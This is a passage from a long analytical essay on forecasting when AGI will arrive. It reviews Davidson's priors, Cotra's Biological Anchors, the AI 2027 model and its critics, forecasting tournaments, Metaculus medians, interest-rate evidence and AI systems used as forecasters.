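The 70 failures have had little effect on these figures. In 1956 the same two starting points would have given 3.2% and 9.2% for the first ten years. On this model, a sceptic who gives AGI less than a 1% chance in the next decade can't rely on the long record of failure alone, and must also have thought from the start that AGI would probably take more than nine centuries.

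The result depends on the first-year chance, for which Davidson had only weak evidence. He listed 11 ambitious goals that scientists and engineers had reached, which took a median of 75 years. The list leaves out projects that failed, so he treated 1 in 50 as an optimistic figure and 1 in 300 as a conservative one. A notable mathematical conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved each year, but proving a theorem may not be much like building AGI. He derived an upper limit of 1 in 130 from the rarity of technologies that transform all of work and society. He settled on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his best guess.

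### Counting effort instead of years

A year in which thousands of people work on AI should probably count for more than a year in which a few dozen do. Davidson therefore tried counting each 1% increase in total researcher-years as one attempt. He estimated that AI research was growing by about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research as a whole, so each calendar year of AI research counts as about two and a half years at the overall American rate. With the 1 in 300 starting point, this raises the chance of AGI in the ten years after 2026 from 2.6% to about 5%.

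He also tried counting each 1% increase in the compute used for the largest training run. By his figures, this compute grew by nearly 18 factors of ten between 1956 and 2020, starting from what a dollar would buy in 1956. He expected about 3.3 more by 2036 if the largest run then cost $100 million, and 6.3 more if it cost $100 billion. Someone who was very optimistic about AGI in 1956 should put the probability of it arriving by 2036 at roughly the share of the 1956–2036 growth that comes after 2020. That gives 16% (3.3 out of 21) for the $100 million run and 26% (6.3 out of 24) for the $100 billion run. More cautious initial views give lower probabilities.

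The table shows Davidson's estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036, as seen from the end of 2020.

| What counts as an attempt | First-year chance of 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 300 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100, counting failures only from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Davidson combined the three ways of counting, with a 10% initial weight on AGI being impossible, and got an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. Other inputs he found plausible gave chances from 1% to 18%. His central estimate of the chance by 2100 was 20%. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) notes that his median date is therefore after the end of the century.

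Compute soon grew faster than his cheaper case assumed. At the 4.5-fold yearly growth described earlier, developers would need about five years after GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, to achieve the growth that this case spread over sixteen years.

The main objection to the model is that it leaves out what AI can do. The isolated forecaster doesn't know about systems such as ChatGPT, so she counts the years since 2020 as six more failures to build AGI and lowers her estimate slightly, whereas many people who used the new systems raised theirs. Davidson lists this omission among the weaknesses of his method, but in 2021 he thought it made his near-term estimates too high, because the best AI systems of the time were clearly far from AGI. He meant the result as a starting point for forecasters to adjust for such evidence.

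A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* called the method useless, objecting that there was never a clear-cut first attempt at AGI, let alone one with a sensible probability. Davidson's best answer is that the details of the attempts matter less than they seem to. In a version where researchers had to complete several steps in order, early success was almost impossible, but after a few decades the yearly chance of success was within a factor of two of the simple model's. He also avoids a fault of Laplace's rule, which gives different answers for the early years depending on whether an attempt lasts a day, a year or 30 years. If the forecaster first sets the chance of success within, say, 20 years, and calculates the chance per attempt from that, the length of an attempt hardly affects the result.

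The model can't justify a particular year, but it shows which forecasts need other evidence. A forecaster relying only on the past failure to build AGI would need a very unusual starting point to get a probability as high as 50%, or as low as 0.1%, for AGI by 2036.

### Comparing computers with brains

Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, known as *Biological Anchors*, tried to estimate how far AI was from becoming transformative. Cotra told AXRP in 2021 that she meant software that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25.

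She began with the brain, which by her central estimate does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) per second. She then considered several ways of estimating how much compute it would take to train a machine with similar abilities, and gave each a weight:

| Basis of the estimate | Weight |
|---|---|
| The computation a brain does while growing up, about 10²⁴ FLOP over 30 years | 5% |
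| A brain-sized neural network that learns from tasks lasting seconds | 20% |
| The same, with tasks lasting minutes or hours | 30% |
| The same, with tasks lasting days or years | 15% |
| A network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| The computation in all animals' nervous systems throughout evolution, about 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% |

The remaining 10% covered the possibility that none of these would be enough. Task length matters because a network learns from feedback. If it takes a month to find out whether the network did well, each lesson uses far more compute than if it takes a second.

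Cotra then estimated how much compute a developer could afford each year. She assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and that spending would double every two years until it reached about 1% of GDP. She expected the price of compute to halve roughly every two and a half years, and better algorithms to make the same compute about 30% more effective each year. Her probability that transformative AI is affordable by a given year is the total probability she assigned to the compute requirements that developers could meet by then.

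In a simplified version of this calculation, transformative AI needs 10³⁵ FLOP with the algorithms of 2020, when a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP. In 2025, $1 billion buys 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which better algorithms make as useful as 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP with the 2020 algorithms. If spending can grow without limit, this figure doubles about every nine months and reaches 10³⁵ in 2045. Each extra factor of ten in the requirement delays the date by 2.6 years. The lifetime and evolution estimates differ by 17 factors of ten, so choosing one over the other moves the date by about 44 years.

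The full model gave a median date of about 2050 for transformative AI, with a 15% chance by 2036. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) moved the median to 2040 and raised the chance by 2036 to 35%. Cotra had come to think that a less capable system could be transformative and that developers might get further by training on short tasks. AI had also progressed faster than she expected.

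### Bounding a date and pinpointing it

In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that Cotra's method repeated a mistake made by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in the 1980s had used the brain's computing power to predict human-equivalent machines by about 2010. Yudkowsky pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would expect AGI to arrive once computers could draw 20 watts. Evolution and engineers work so differently that the computation one needed may be a very poor guide to what the other will need. Much better algorithms could cut the requirement by many factors of ten, and nobody could learn when that would happen by studying the brain.

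Holden Karnofsky replied that most of this criticism targeted assumptions the report had not made. He used the model to bound the date of AGI rather than pinpoint it. He argued that even if researchers find no better method, they can probably build AGI by training a network the size of a brain on an enormous amount of data, and that developers might well be able to afford this within this century. A better method would only bring the date forward. This is a reasonable argument that AGI is likely before 2100, although it assumes that a big enough network trained this way would work. But it doesn't support 2050 over 2035, and many readers remembered the report mainly for its median date.

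Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander, compares Cotra's assumptions with what has happened since. She was close on spending and on how much compute a dollar would buy. Her large error was assuming that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when they improved by about 200%. In the simplified version above, changing only this number moves the date from 2045 to 2033. Alexander considers her report remarkably prescient about the AI boom but no longer finds its date plausible.

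His arithmetic is convincing, but his explanation probably makes the error look too easy to fix. In 2022 Cotra lowered her median to 2040 by changing several other assumptions, rather than simply raising the figure for algorithms. Many different changes would have produced an earlier date, so correcting one assumption afterwards doesn't show that the rest were right. Readers of *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* were still arguing about whether her method had survived the error. Yudkowsky's warning also looks better in hindsight, because the trend Cotra misjudged was the one that depended on new ideas. That trend was also much harder to measure than chip prices.

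### AI that speeds up AI research

Cotra treated progress in algorithms as a steady trend. In Davidson's 2023 model of how quickly AI might advance around the time it reaches human level, AI instead takes over a growing share of the research, so better AI speeds up progress. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 rerun of this kind of model with newer data, which gave a central estimate of around 2030. They add that no independent group has systematically replicated or stress-tested Davidson's model or Cotra's.

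The forecast behind *AI 2027* used a similar feedback loop. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, who did most of the modelling, forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, roughly an AI that does the coding work of AI researchers far faster and more cheaply than people. Their simpler method started from METR's task horizon. In early 2025, the best AI could complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take a person 15 minutes. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about a month and a half of work, and Lifland thought ten years. They gave about 40% probability to the horizon doubling steadily every four and a half months, and another 40% to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

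| Required horizon | Doublings from 15 minutes | Time at a steady 4.5 months per doubling | Time if each doubling takes 10% less than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years of work | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |

The table counts 2,000 working hours as a year. The shape of the curve matters more than the threshold here. Lifland's much higher threshold delays the superhuman coder by more than two years on the steady curve, but by only about eight months on the superexponential curve.

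The forecasters then shortened these times to allow for AI's help with research. They assumed that AI was already speeding up progress on algorithms by about 10%, and that by the time a superhuman coder arrived, progress would be several times as fast as with human researchers alone. In their simulation, each day produced more than a day's worth of ordinary progress, which made the next day's progress slightly faster. They repeated the simulation many times, drawing most of the inputs at random from ranges they considered plausible, to get a distribution of dates.

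They preferred a second, more complicated method. It started from the date when AI would match the best people on RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks. It then added time for extending the task horizon and for the differences between tests and real work, such as larger programs and less feedback. At the central estimates, extending the horizon took about 18 months and closing the other gaps took about two years, before counting the speed-up from AI. Without that speed-up, Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was four years later.

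### The dispute over the *AI 2027* model

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model, aimed mainly at its superexponential curve. If the first doubling of the horizon takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time, then even infinitely many doublings take a total of only 4.5/0.1, or 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite in under four years wherever it starts. A reader tested this by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation still gave a median of 2035. The forecast date therefore depends mainly on the assumed curve and very little on how much work today's AI can do.

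The curve also fitted the past poorly. When titotal ran the speed-up backwards, it implied that AI progress in 2025 was about two-thirds faster than in 2022, but Jurkovic's own estimate of AI's help was 3% to 30%. To show how little the data constrained the forecast, titotal fitted two curves that matched METR's past measurements about equally well. By 2030, one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

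The code and its presentation also had problems. The write-up showed a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation did not use it. It used the forecasters' own ranges for the date when AI would match the best people, and these differed considerably from the curve's results. A widely shared graph of the "AI 2027" trend did not come from the model either. Lifland confirmed that he and his colleagues had meant it only as a rough illustration.

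Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo acknowledged several mistakes, promised corrections and paid titotal a $500 bounty, but they still defended the curve. They thought a person who can manage a one-month project needs little extra skill to manage a two-month one, so later doublings might be easier for AI too. They also pointed to the recent acceleration in METR's data. Above all, they maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, and they challenged critics to produce a better model. They first said the critique would not change their overall median significantly, but later added that it might.

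Titotal had the stronger argument about the model itself. A recent acceleration is some evidence that progress will keep accelerating, but it doesn't favour a curve that becomes infinite over one that doesn't. The wider claim is harder to dismiss, because fast enough exponential growth would also produce a superhuman coder within a few years. A year or two of data would not have settled the dispute either. After 18 months, the exponential curve gives an 80% horizon of 4 hours and the superexponential one about 7 hours, before any speed-up from AI research. METR's recent measurements have been much too uncertain to distinguish between the two.

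### Later, then earlier

Lifland soon published a revised version that treated the rate of acceleration as uncertain and moved his median for a superhuman coder to 2030, a year or two later than before. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced it with a new model, in which human researchers, AI coders and compute for experiments together produce better algorithms. These combine with compute for training to produce more capable AI, which then does more of the research. The model also treats the ability to choose good experiments separately from the ability to write code, so an AI that programs brilliantly may still be unable to do everything a researcher does. It gave later dates mainly because the forecasters now assumed that AI would help less before it could fully automate coding. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for AGI were about three years later than when they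 published the scenario.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they found that the quantities they had predicted for 2025 were advancing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, a year of the scenario takes about 18 months. If the rest of the scenario slowed down equally, AI would automate coding in mid-2028 and superintelligence would follow in mid-2030. At the time, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automation of coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. A later grading by the project put the pace at 70% to 90%.

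These are good results for a scenario that many people had dismissed as science fiction, and the forecasters acknowledged that events had moved more slowly than the scenario described. But the grades cover the easiest part of the forecast, because for 2025 the scenario mostly extended existing trends, such as those in benchmark scores and revenue. The rapid acceleration comes later, after AI takes over the coding, and a good grade for 2025 is only weak evidence that it will happen.

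During 2026 the forecasters moved their dates earlier again, partly because of the coding surveys at Anthropic. In November they forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. This is a more demanding milestone than automated coding. METR's October assessment of Anthropic provides some tentative outside support for the feedback loop.

These medians moved several years in one direction and then back within about 18 months, which shows how much they depend on recent evidence about a few uncertain quantities. It is reasonable to revise a forecast when new evidence arrives, but anyone who bases a ten-year plan on the latest figure can expect it to change again.

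### What a model adds to its author's judgement

All three models depend on guessed numbers. Davidson guessed the chance of success in the first year, Cotra guessed the weights on her estimates, and Lifland and Jurkovic guessed the task length a superhuman coder would need. A sceptic might reasonably ask why the result is better than a direct guess at the date.

One advantage of these models is that other people can find the mistakes in them. Cotra treated spending, chip prices and algorithms separately, so reviewers could later see that she had been nearly right about two of them and badly wrong about the third. If she had given only the date 2050, critics would have known that it looked too late but would have had much less idea why.

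Varying a model's inputs can also show which disagreements matter. When Davidson set the first-year chance at 1 in 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 stayed between 4.1% and 4.8% whether he began counting failures in 1945, 1956 or 2000. Raising the first-year chance from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 raised the chance of AGI by 2036 from 1.5% to 8.9%, so the first-year chance is more worth arguing about than the starting date. The *AI 2027* forecasters would have helped their readers by publishing such tests prominently from the start. One critic complained that two sources of acceleration almost completely determined the result but got far too little prominence in the public write-up. Lifland agreed that more tests would have been better, but thought they would have taken a long time and left the main conclusion much the same.

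A calculation can make a guess look like a measurement. A simulation that draws its inputs at random thousands of times produces a smooth curve and a median quotable to the month. The curve covers uncertainty about the inputs, but it covers uncertainty about the model's structure only if the modeller has included other structures. Models with different structures can give very different dates. A commenter in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* recalls that, among Open Philanthropy's models, Cotra's gave a median about 30 years away, Davidson's historical model gave a much later date, and his model of AI-assisted research gave a much earlier one. Someone who had seen only one of them would have overestimated how precisely the organisation could predict the date.

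Modellers may also adjust their inputs until the output seems sensible. Davidson says he sometimes did this, rejecting inputs that gave a probability of AGI he found unreasonable. This is a good way to make one's beliefs consistent, but the result is not independent evidence for them. If three forecasters each adjust a different model until it gives 2035, their agreement does not confirm that date.

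The best protection is to publish what the model implies for the next year or two. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for forecasting powerful AI by early 2027, but puts the chance at only about 6% and criticizes the company for making no intermediate predictions. Outsiders therefore had to work out what AI should have been able to do by mid-2026 if the company was right. A model can easily produce such predictions, since it has to project progress through 2026 to reach any later date. They are most useful when rival models' predictions differ by more than the measurement error.

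## Asking experts, forecasters and markets

Anyone who distrusts timeline models can instead ask superforecasters, who have a good forecasting record, and check how well they have forecast AI so far. Most of them qualified by finishing in the top 2% of a forecasting contest on elections, wars and other world events, which an American intelligence agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. They kept beating other participants in later years, so their results were not just luck.

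### What skilled forecasters do

Skilled forecasters often begin by splitting a question into parts. Suppose the question is whether a trade treaty will be in force by next June. The two governments have to sign it, and then each parliament has to ratify it. A forecaster gives these three steps probabilities of 60%, 80% and 70%, each assuming the earlier ones succeed, and multiplies them to get 34%. She then looks for a base rate. If only one in five comparable treaties took effect within a year, she needs a good reason to stay at 34%, and might settle on 27%.

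*AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of experiments by Metaculus, provides some evidence that base rates help. In a tournament for forecasting bots in autumn 2025, 40% of the 15 most successful builders said their bots calculated base rates rigorously, compared with 7% of the lower half of prize winners. This is only a correlation, and careful builders probably did other things well too.

Averaging several people's forecasts also helps, because some of their errors cancel out. If each person's error has variance s², and the errors of any two people have correlation ρ, the error in the average of n forecasts has variance

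s²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If individual forecasts are typically off by 20 percentage points and their errors are uncorrelated, averaging 25 of them reduces the error to 4 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging reduces the error only to about 14 points, and asking a million people would hardly improve it. Organisers therefore try to keep forecasts independent. In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously over several rounds, so they can learn from each other's reasons without deferring to the most eminent among them. Sarma and colleagues note that researchers have applied this method to AI.

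Good forecasters also track their accuracy and revise their forecasts often, usually by small amounts. They should not be able to predict the direction of their own revisions. Someone who gives an event a 20% chance today and expects to say 30% next month should say 30% now.

Most of the evidence that these methods work comes from questions that are settled within about a year. A 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues, described in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026), found that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could distinguish events that would happen from those that would not as reliably as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead. Few AGI forecasts look only 300 days ahead. For much longer lead times, the best evidence is still Tetlock's small 25-year study.

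### The Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and related risks. They worked in teams and could earn money for accurate forecasts and for arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* describes those outcomes.

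The table shows the probability each group had assigned to the results AI later achieved. MATH has competition problems for school students, MMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and QuALITY has questions about long passages.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
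| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on all four questions, but this is weaker evidence of greater skill than it seems. If the four results were independent, the experts would have given the whole set about 65 times the probability that the superforecasters did. But an advance that raises a model's score on one of these tests usually raises its scores on the others, so the results are closer to a single event, to which the experts gave two to four times the superforecasters' probability.

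Both groups made the opposite mistake about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. It actually cost $7.50. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. So neither group generally underestimated new technology. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters on both subjects, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

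Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The medians of the participants' forecasts were much more accurate than the individual forecasts. They may have been slightly better than assuming no change, but there was no sign that they beat extending the trend.

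### The LEAP panel and Todd's scoring

Since June 2025 the institute has also surveyed a Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first answers from the panel's 339 experts, who include highly cited computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists. They disagreed widely. For example, a quarter of them put the chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous mathematical questions, by 2040 at more than 81%, and another quarter put it at less than 30%. About half the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

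In October 2026 Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months, including LEAP's and his own, with what had happened. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress most, that AI experts had done better but still underestimated it, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. The table combines his figures with the institute's.

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
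|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | 75% by 2030 (median expert) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 14% in 2026 (median expert) | 33% or 53% by about the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% task horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
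| Share of work done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

The two outcomes for LiveCodeBench Pro come from different sources. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* gives the lower one, which is GPT-5.2's score on problems from the third quarter of 2025. A reader pointed out that this meant solving five of 15 problems. Todd's 53% would be eight of 15, so a different set of problems or a later model could explain the gap. Both figures are far above the median forecast, although scores based on so few problems are imprecise.

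The last row is a weaker example of underestimation. Murphy and colleagues had told the panel that people were using AI in 2% of working hours, but a later version of the source for that figure implied about 4.1% at the end of 2024. If Todd's 5.7% measures the same thing, AI use grew by about 40% from then. A forecaster who started from 2% and predicted 4% expected use to double, and so would have underestimated its level but overestimated its growth.

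Todd's own forecasts were better than most. In his formal forecasts for LEAP, three outcomes fell within his range, and in the other two he expected slower progress than occurred. He and most other forecasters also correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. His median forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

The most surprising result may be an unconfirmed one in mathematics. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem. Todd estimated a 7% chance that AI would solve one of the prize problems by the end of 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the Millennium Prize Problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians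 may need several years to validate the proof, so it is too early to score forecasters on it. OpenAI has also claimed solutions to hundreds of other open problems. If even a few of the important solutions are correct, the survey's median of 2054 will look much too late.

Another group of forecasters came much closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which 421 people, many of them early in AI careers, forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Their median forecast for the best FrontierMath score was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. They were also nearly right about METR's research engineering tasks, but too low on a cybersecurity test (62% instead of 82%) and too high on a programming test (88% instead of 80.9%). Half of them expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030, so they were not a typical group. Yet even they underestimated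 the annualised revenue of the three companies in one question, forecasting $16 billion when the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

### Why most forecasts were too low

Scott Alexander discussed the problem with staff of the Forecasting Research Institute and described their views on Astral Codex Ten. Some doubted that there was anything to explain, because most AI capabilities improve together and dozens of wrong forecasts might amount to one piece of bad luck. If the tournament's four AI results were independent, the chance of all four occurring would be about 1 in 32,000, based on the superforecasters' probabilities. If the results always occurred together, the chance could be as high as 2.3%, the lowest probability the superforecasters gave to any of the four.

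Bad luck is a less convincing explanation when forecasters know that earlier forecasts were too low and still guess too low themselves. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of AI's score on MATH in mid-2022. The forecasters expected about 13%, but AI scored 50%. The tournament's participants gave their final answers after that result and were still too low. Three years later, LEAP's experts also guessed too low.

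Others at the institute suspected that the usual forecasting method works badly for AI. A forecaster who starts from the normal pace of technology and adjusts only slightly for recent progress will underestimate progress for as long as a fast trend continues. The evidence supports this fairly well. Todd's forecasts, which were often halfway between the old trend and the new one, made this mistake. Epoch AI found that some people whose forecasts for the cybersecurity test were too low had stressed the test's difficulty instead of extending past scores. Extending a trend also takes the outside view, with AI's own recent history as the reference class. The forecasters may have erred by choosing a slower reference class.

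The choice of questions could also exaggerate the error. The institute wrote its questions before anyone knew the answers, so it couldn't have chosen them because forecasters had underestimated the results. But people who write questions about AI like benchmarks because they are easy to score, and developers work hard to improve their AI's scores on them. On questions about society, the errors went in both directions. Epoch AI's forecasters underestimated revenue by almost half, but expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, when only about 0.6% did. However, people also underestimated AI on some tasks chosen because AI was bad at them. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Jessica Taylor recalls expecting in 2023 that AI would still fail in 2025 at a word puzzle that was easy for people, or at something similar, and she now marks that prediction as false.

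Most of the error in the benchmark forecasts probably came from using reference classes in which progress was slow. Given the mix of questions, forecasts of everything else about AI won't necessarily be too low as well.

### Should AGI dates move earlier?

A forecaster who underestimated benchmark scores may need to revise her AGI forecast, but how much depends on what she thinks benchmarks measure. Suppose she gave AGI by 2035 a 30% chance. If the recent scores were twice as likely if AGI arrives by then as if it doesn't, she should raise that to 46%. If they were only 1.2 times as likely, she should raise it to 34%.

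Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil disagree about AGI dates partly because Erdil thinks high benchmark scores are a weaker sign of progress towards AGI than Lifland does. Both could expect the same scores next year, so we couldn't tell from a correct forecast of FrontierMath which of them is right. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 made more aggressive benchmark forecasts than people who expected it later, and were about equally accurate. In the Persuasion Tournament, accuracy on the first 38 questions had no meaningful correlation with views about the risks of the coming century.

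As with task horizons, the case for moving to an earlier date is strongest for people who predicted a late one because they expected slow progress on the tests themselves. It is much weaker for those who think AI is decades away from learning from experience as people do.

People who have forecast AI capabilities well may be worse at forecasting the politics and economics that could speed up or delay AGI. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* and finds that its technical predictions, including chatbots that write notes to themselves before answering, mostly held up, while its political and cultural predictions mostly did not.

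Company leaders' past forecasts are another reason for caution. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and perhaps essentially all of it within a year. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025) judged that this had probably not happened seven months later, even at Anthropic. By the company's own count, Claude was writing more than 80% of its merged code in May 2026, 14 months after the forecast, so AI's share had grown as Amodei predicted but far more slowly. Elon Musk's 2019 forecast of over a million Tesla robotaxis on the road the following year was even less accurate.

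Todd suggests that when company leaders expected something in six months, readers should have assumed it would take six to 18. Nobody knows whether the same correction works for longer forecasts. If it does, readers should expect something a leader predicts in three years to take three to nine. Company leaders also want to attract investors and staff, and people may remember the predictions of successful companies better than those of failed ones.

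### Dates from Metaculus and expert panels

Metaculus users have been revising their AGI forecasts for years. On 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Hadshar recorded a median of 2028 for the "weakly general AI" question and 2040 for a harder one. One team in the Persuasion Tournament noted that the median for the harder question had dropped by 15 years in recent months as developers released impressive new models. In late July 2026, the medians were August 2028 for the "weakly general AI" question and October 2032 for the harder one.

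The harder question's median had therefore moved about eight years earlier in under four years, while the easier question's had barely moved. The easier question's median may have changed little partly because a single system has to meet all the criteria, including learning an old video game, and developers have little commercial reason to demonstrate that. The changes in the harder question's median are more worrying, because it should rarely move by 15 years within months if forecasters are weighing the evidence correctly. Metaculus users can also see the current median before they answer, so their forecasts are not independent, and none of them will receive a score until the question closes.

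The forecasts also depended heavily on who was asked. The Persuasion Tournament included a similar question, but it required playing the video game where the harder question required assembling a model car. On the day Metaculus's median was 2040, the median was 2046 among the tournament's AI experts and 2060 among its superforecasters. Only nine AI experts answered, so their median could easily have been several years earlier or later.

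LEAP has since asked about a demanding definition of AGI, a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mostly non-physical occupation. In spring 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by 2100 that such AGI existed. Assuming it arrives by then, the median forecast was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Someone who gave both of the experts' median answers would see a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), so their unconditional median would be later than 2050.

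### Interest rates and share prices

Investors also have to make guesses about the future, and they lose money when they are wrong. In work first published in 2023, the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that long-term interest rates should be high if investors expect transformative AI soon. They started from a standard formula:

r = ρ + γg

Here r is the interest rate after inflation, g is the expected growth of people's consumption, γ measures how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to people as they get richer, and ρ measures how much they prefer to have things sooner. If people expect to be much richer in ten years, they have little reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer more interest.

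With ρ at 1%, γ at 1 and growth of 2%, the interest rate is 3%. If investors gave a 10% chance that AI would raise growth to 30% in some future year, the rate for that year would be between 5% and 6%. Expecting disaster also raises interest rates, because people who think they may die soon have less reason to save. The argument therefore doesn't require investors to agree on whether AI will be good or bad. When Chow and his colleagues first wrote, long-term American rates after inflation were below 2%, so they concluded that investors did not see a high probability of transformative AI arriving soon.

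That was reasonable evidence about what investors expected, but weaker evidence about AI. Government borrowing, central banks and ageing populations also affect interest rates. If a few owners received most of the gains from AI, ordinary savers might not expect to get richer. An investor sure that transformative AI would arrive in 2035 might have to wait years for prices to reflect that view, and would have no use for the profit if the AI killed everyone. Traders who know about AI may therefore be unable or unwilling to correct a mistaken price.

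In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi looked instead at how bond yields changed around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. They found that long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In a standard economic model, this means investors expected less growth than before or thought extreme outcomes, such as extinction or extraordinary abundance, had become less likely. But the sample covers few releases, and other news can move yields over several weeks. A fall in yields also shows only how investors' expectations changed. If they had expected an even better AI model, a release could lower yields while they still thought AGI was near.

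Share prices are harder to interpret. Faster growth would raise companies' future profits, but higher interest rates would reduce what those profits are worth today. A chipmaker's shares might rise sharply because investors expect developers to build many data centres, whether or not those centres ever lead to AGI.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems may now be about as good as skilled people at forecasting over short periods. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, takes some questions from prediction platforms and generates others from data such as share prices. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. A straight-line extrapolation made in October 2025 had predicted parity in November 2026, which was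 only four months too late.

Metaculus compared AI with people more directly, by giving both the same new questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a margin far too small to rule out chance. A year earlier the professionals had won by about 20 points. In September an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to both people and bots. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, cautions that such wins are closer to exhibition results than to strict head-to-head tests.

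The institute acknowledges a weakness in the ForecastBench result, which is that it last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024 and has had to estimate how they would do on later questions. Good Judgment, which has an interest in the matter because it sells superforecasters' predictions, makes the same objection in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. It also objects, in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, that the questions scored so far mostly have the shortest lead times, although some of the benchmark's questions are about events ten years away.

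Researchers can't easily test AI's long-range forecasting on past events, because a recent model's training data already includes the outcomes. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites research showing that models do not forecast properly when told to pretend the outcome is unknown. A fair test would need a model trained only on text written up to, say, 1995. Even then, success at predicting the economy of 2015 might not carry over to forecasting AGI.

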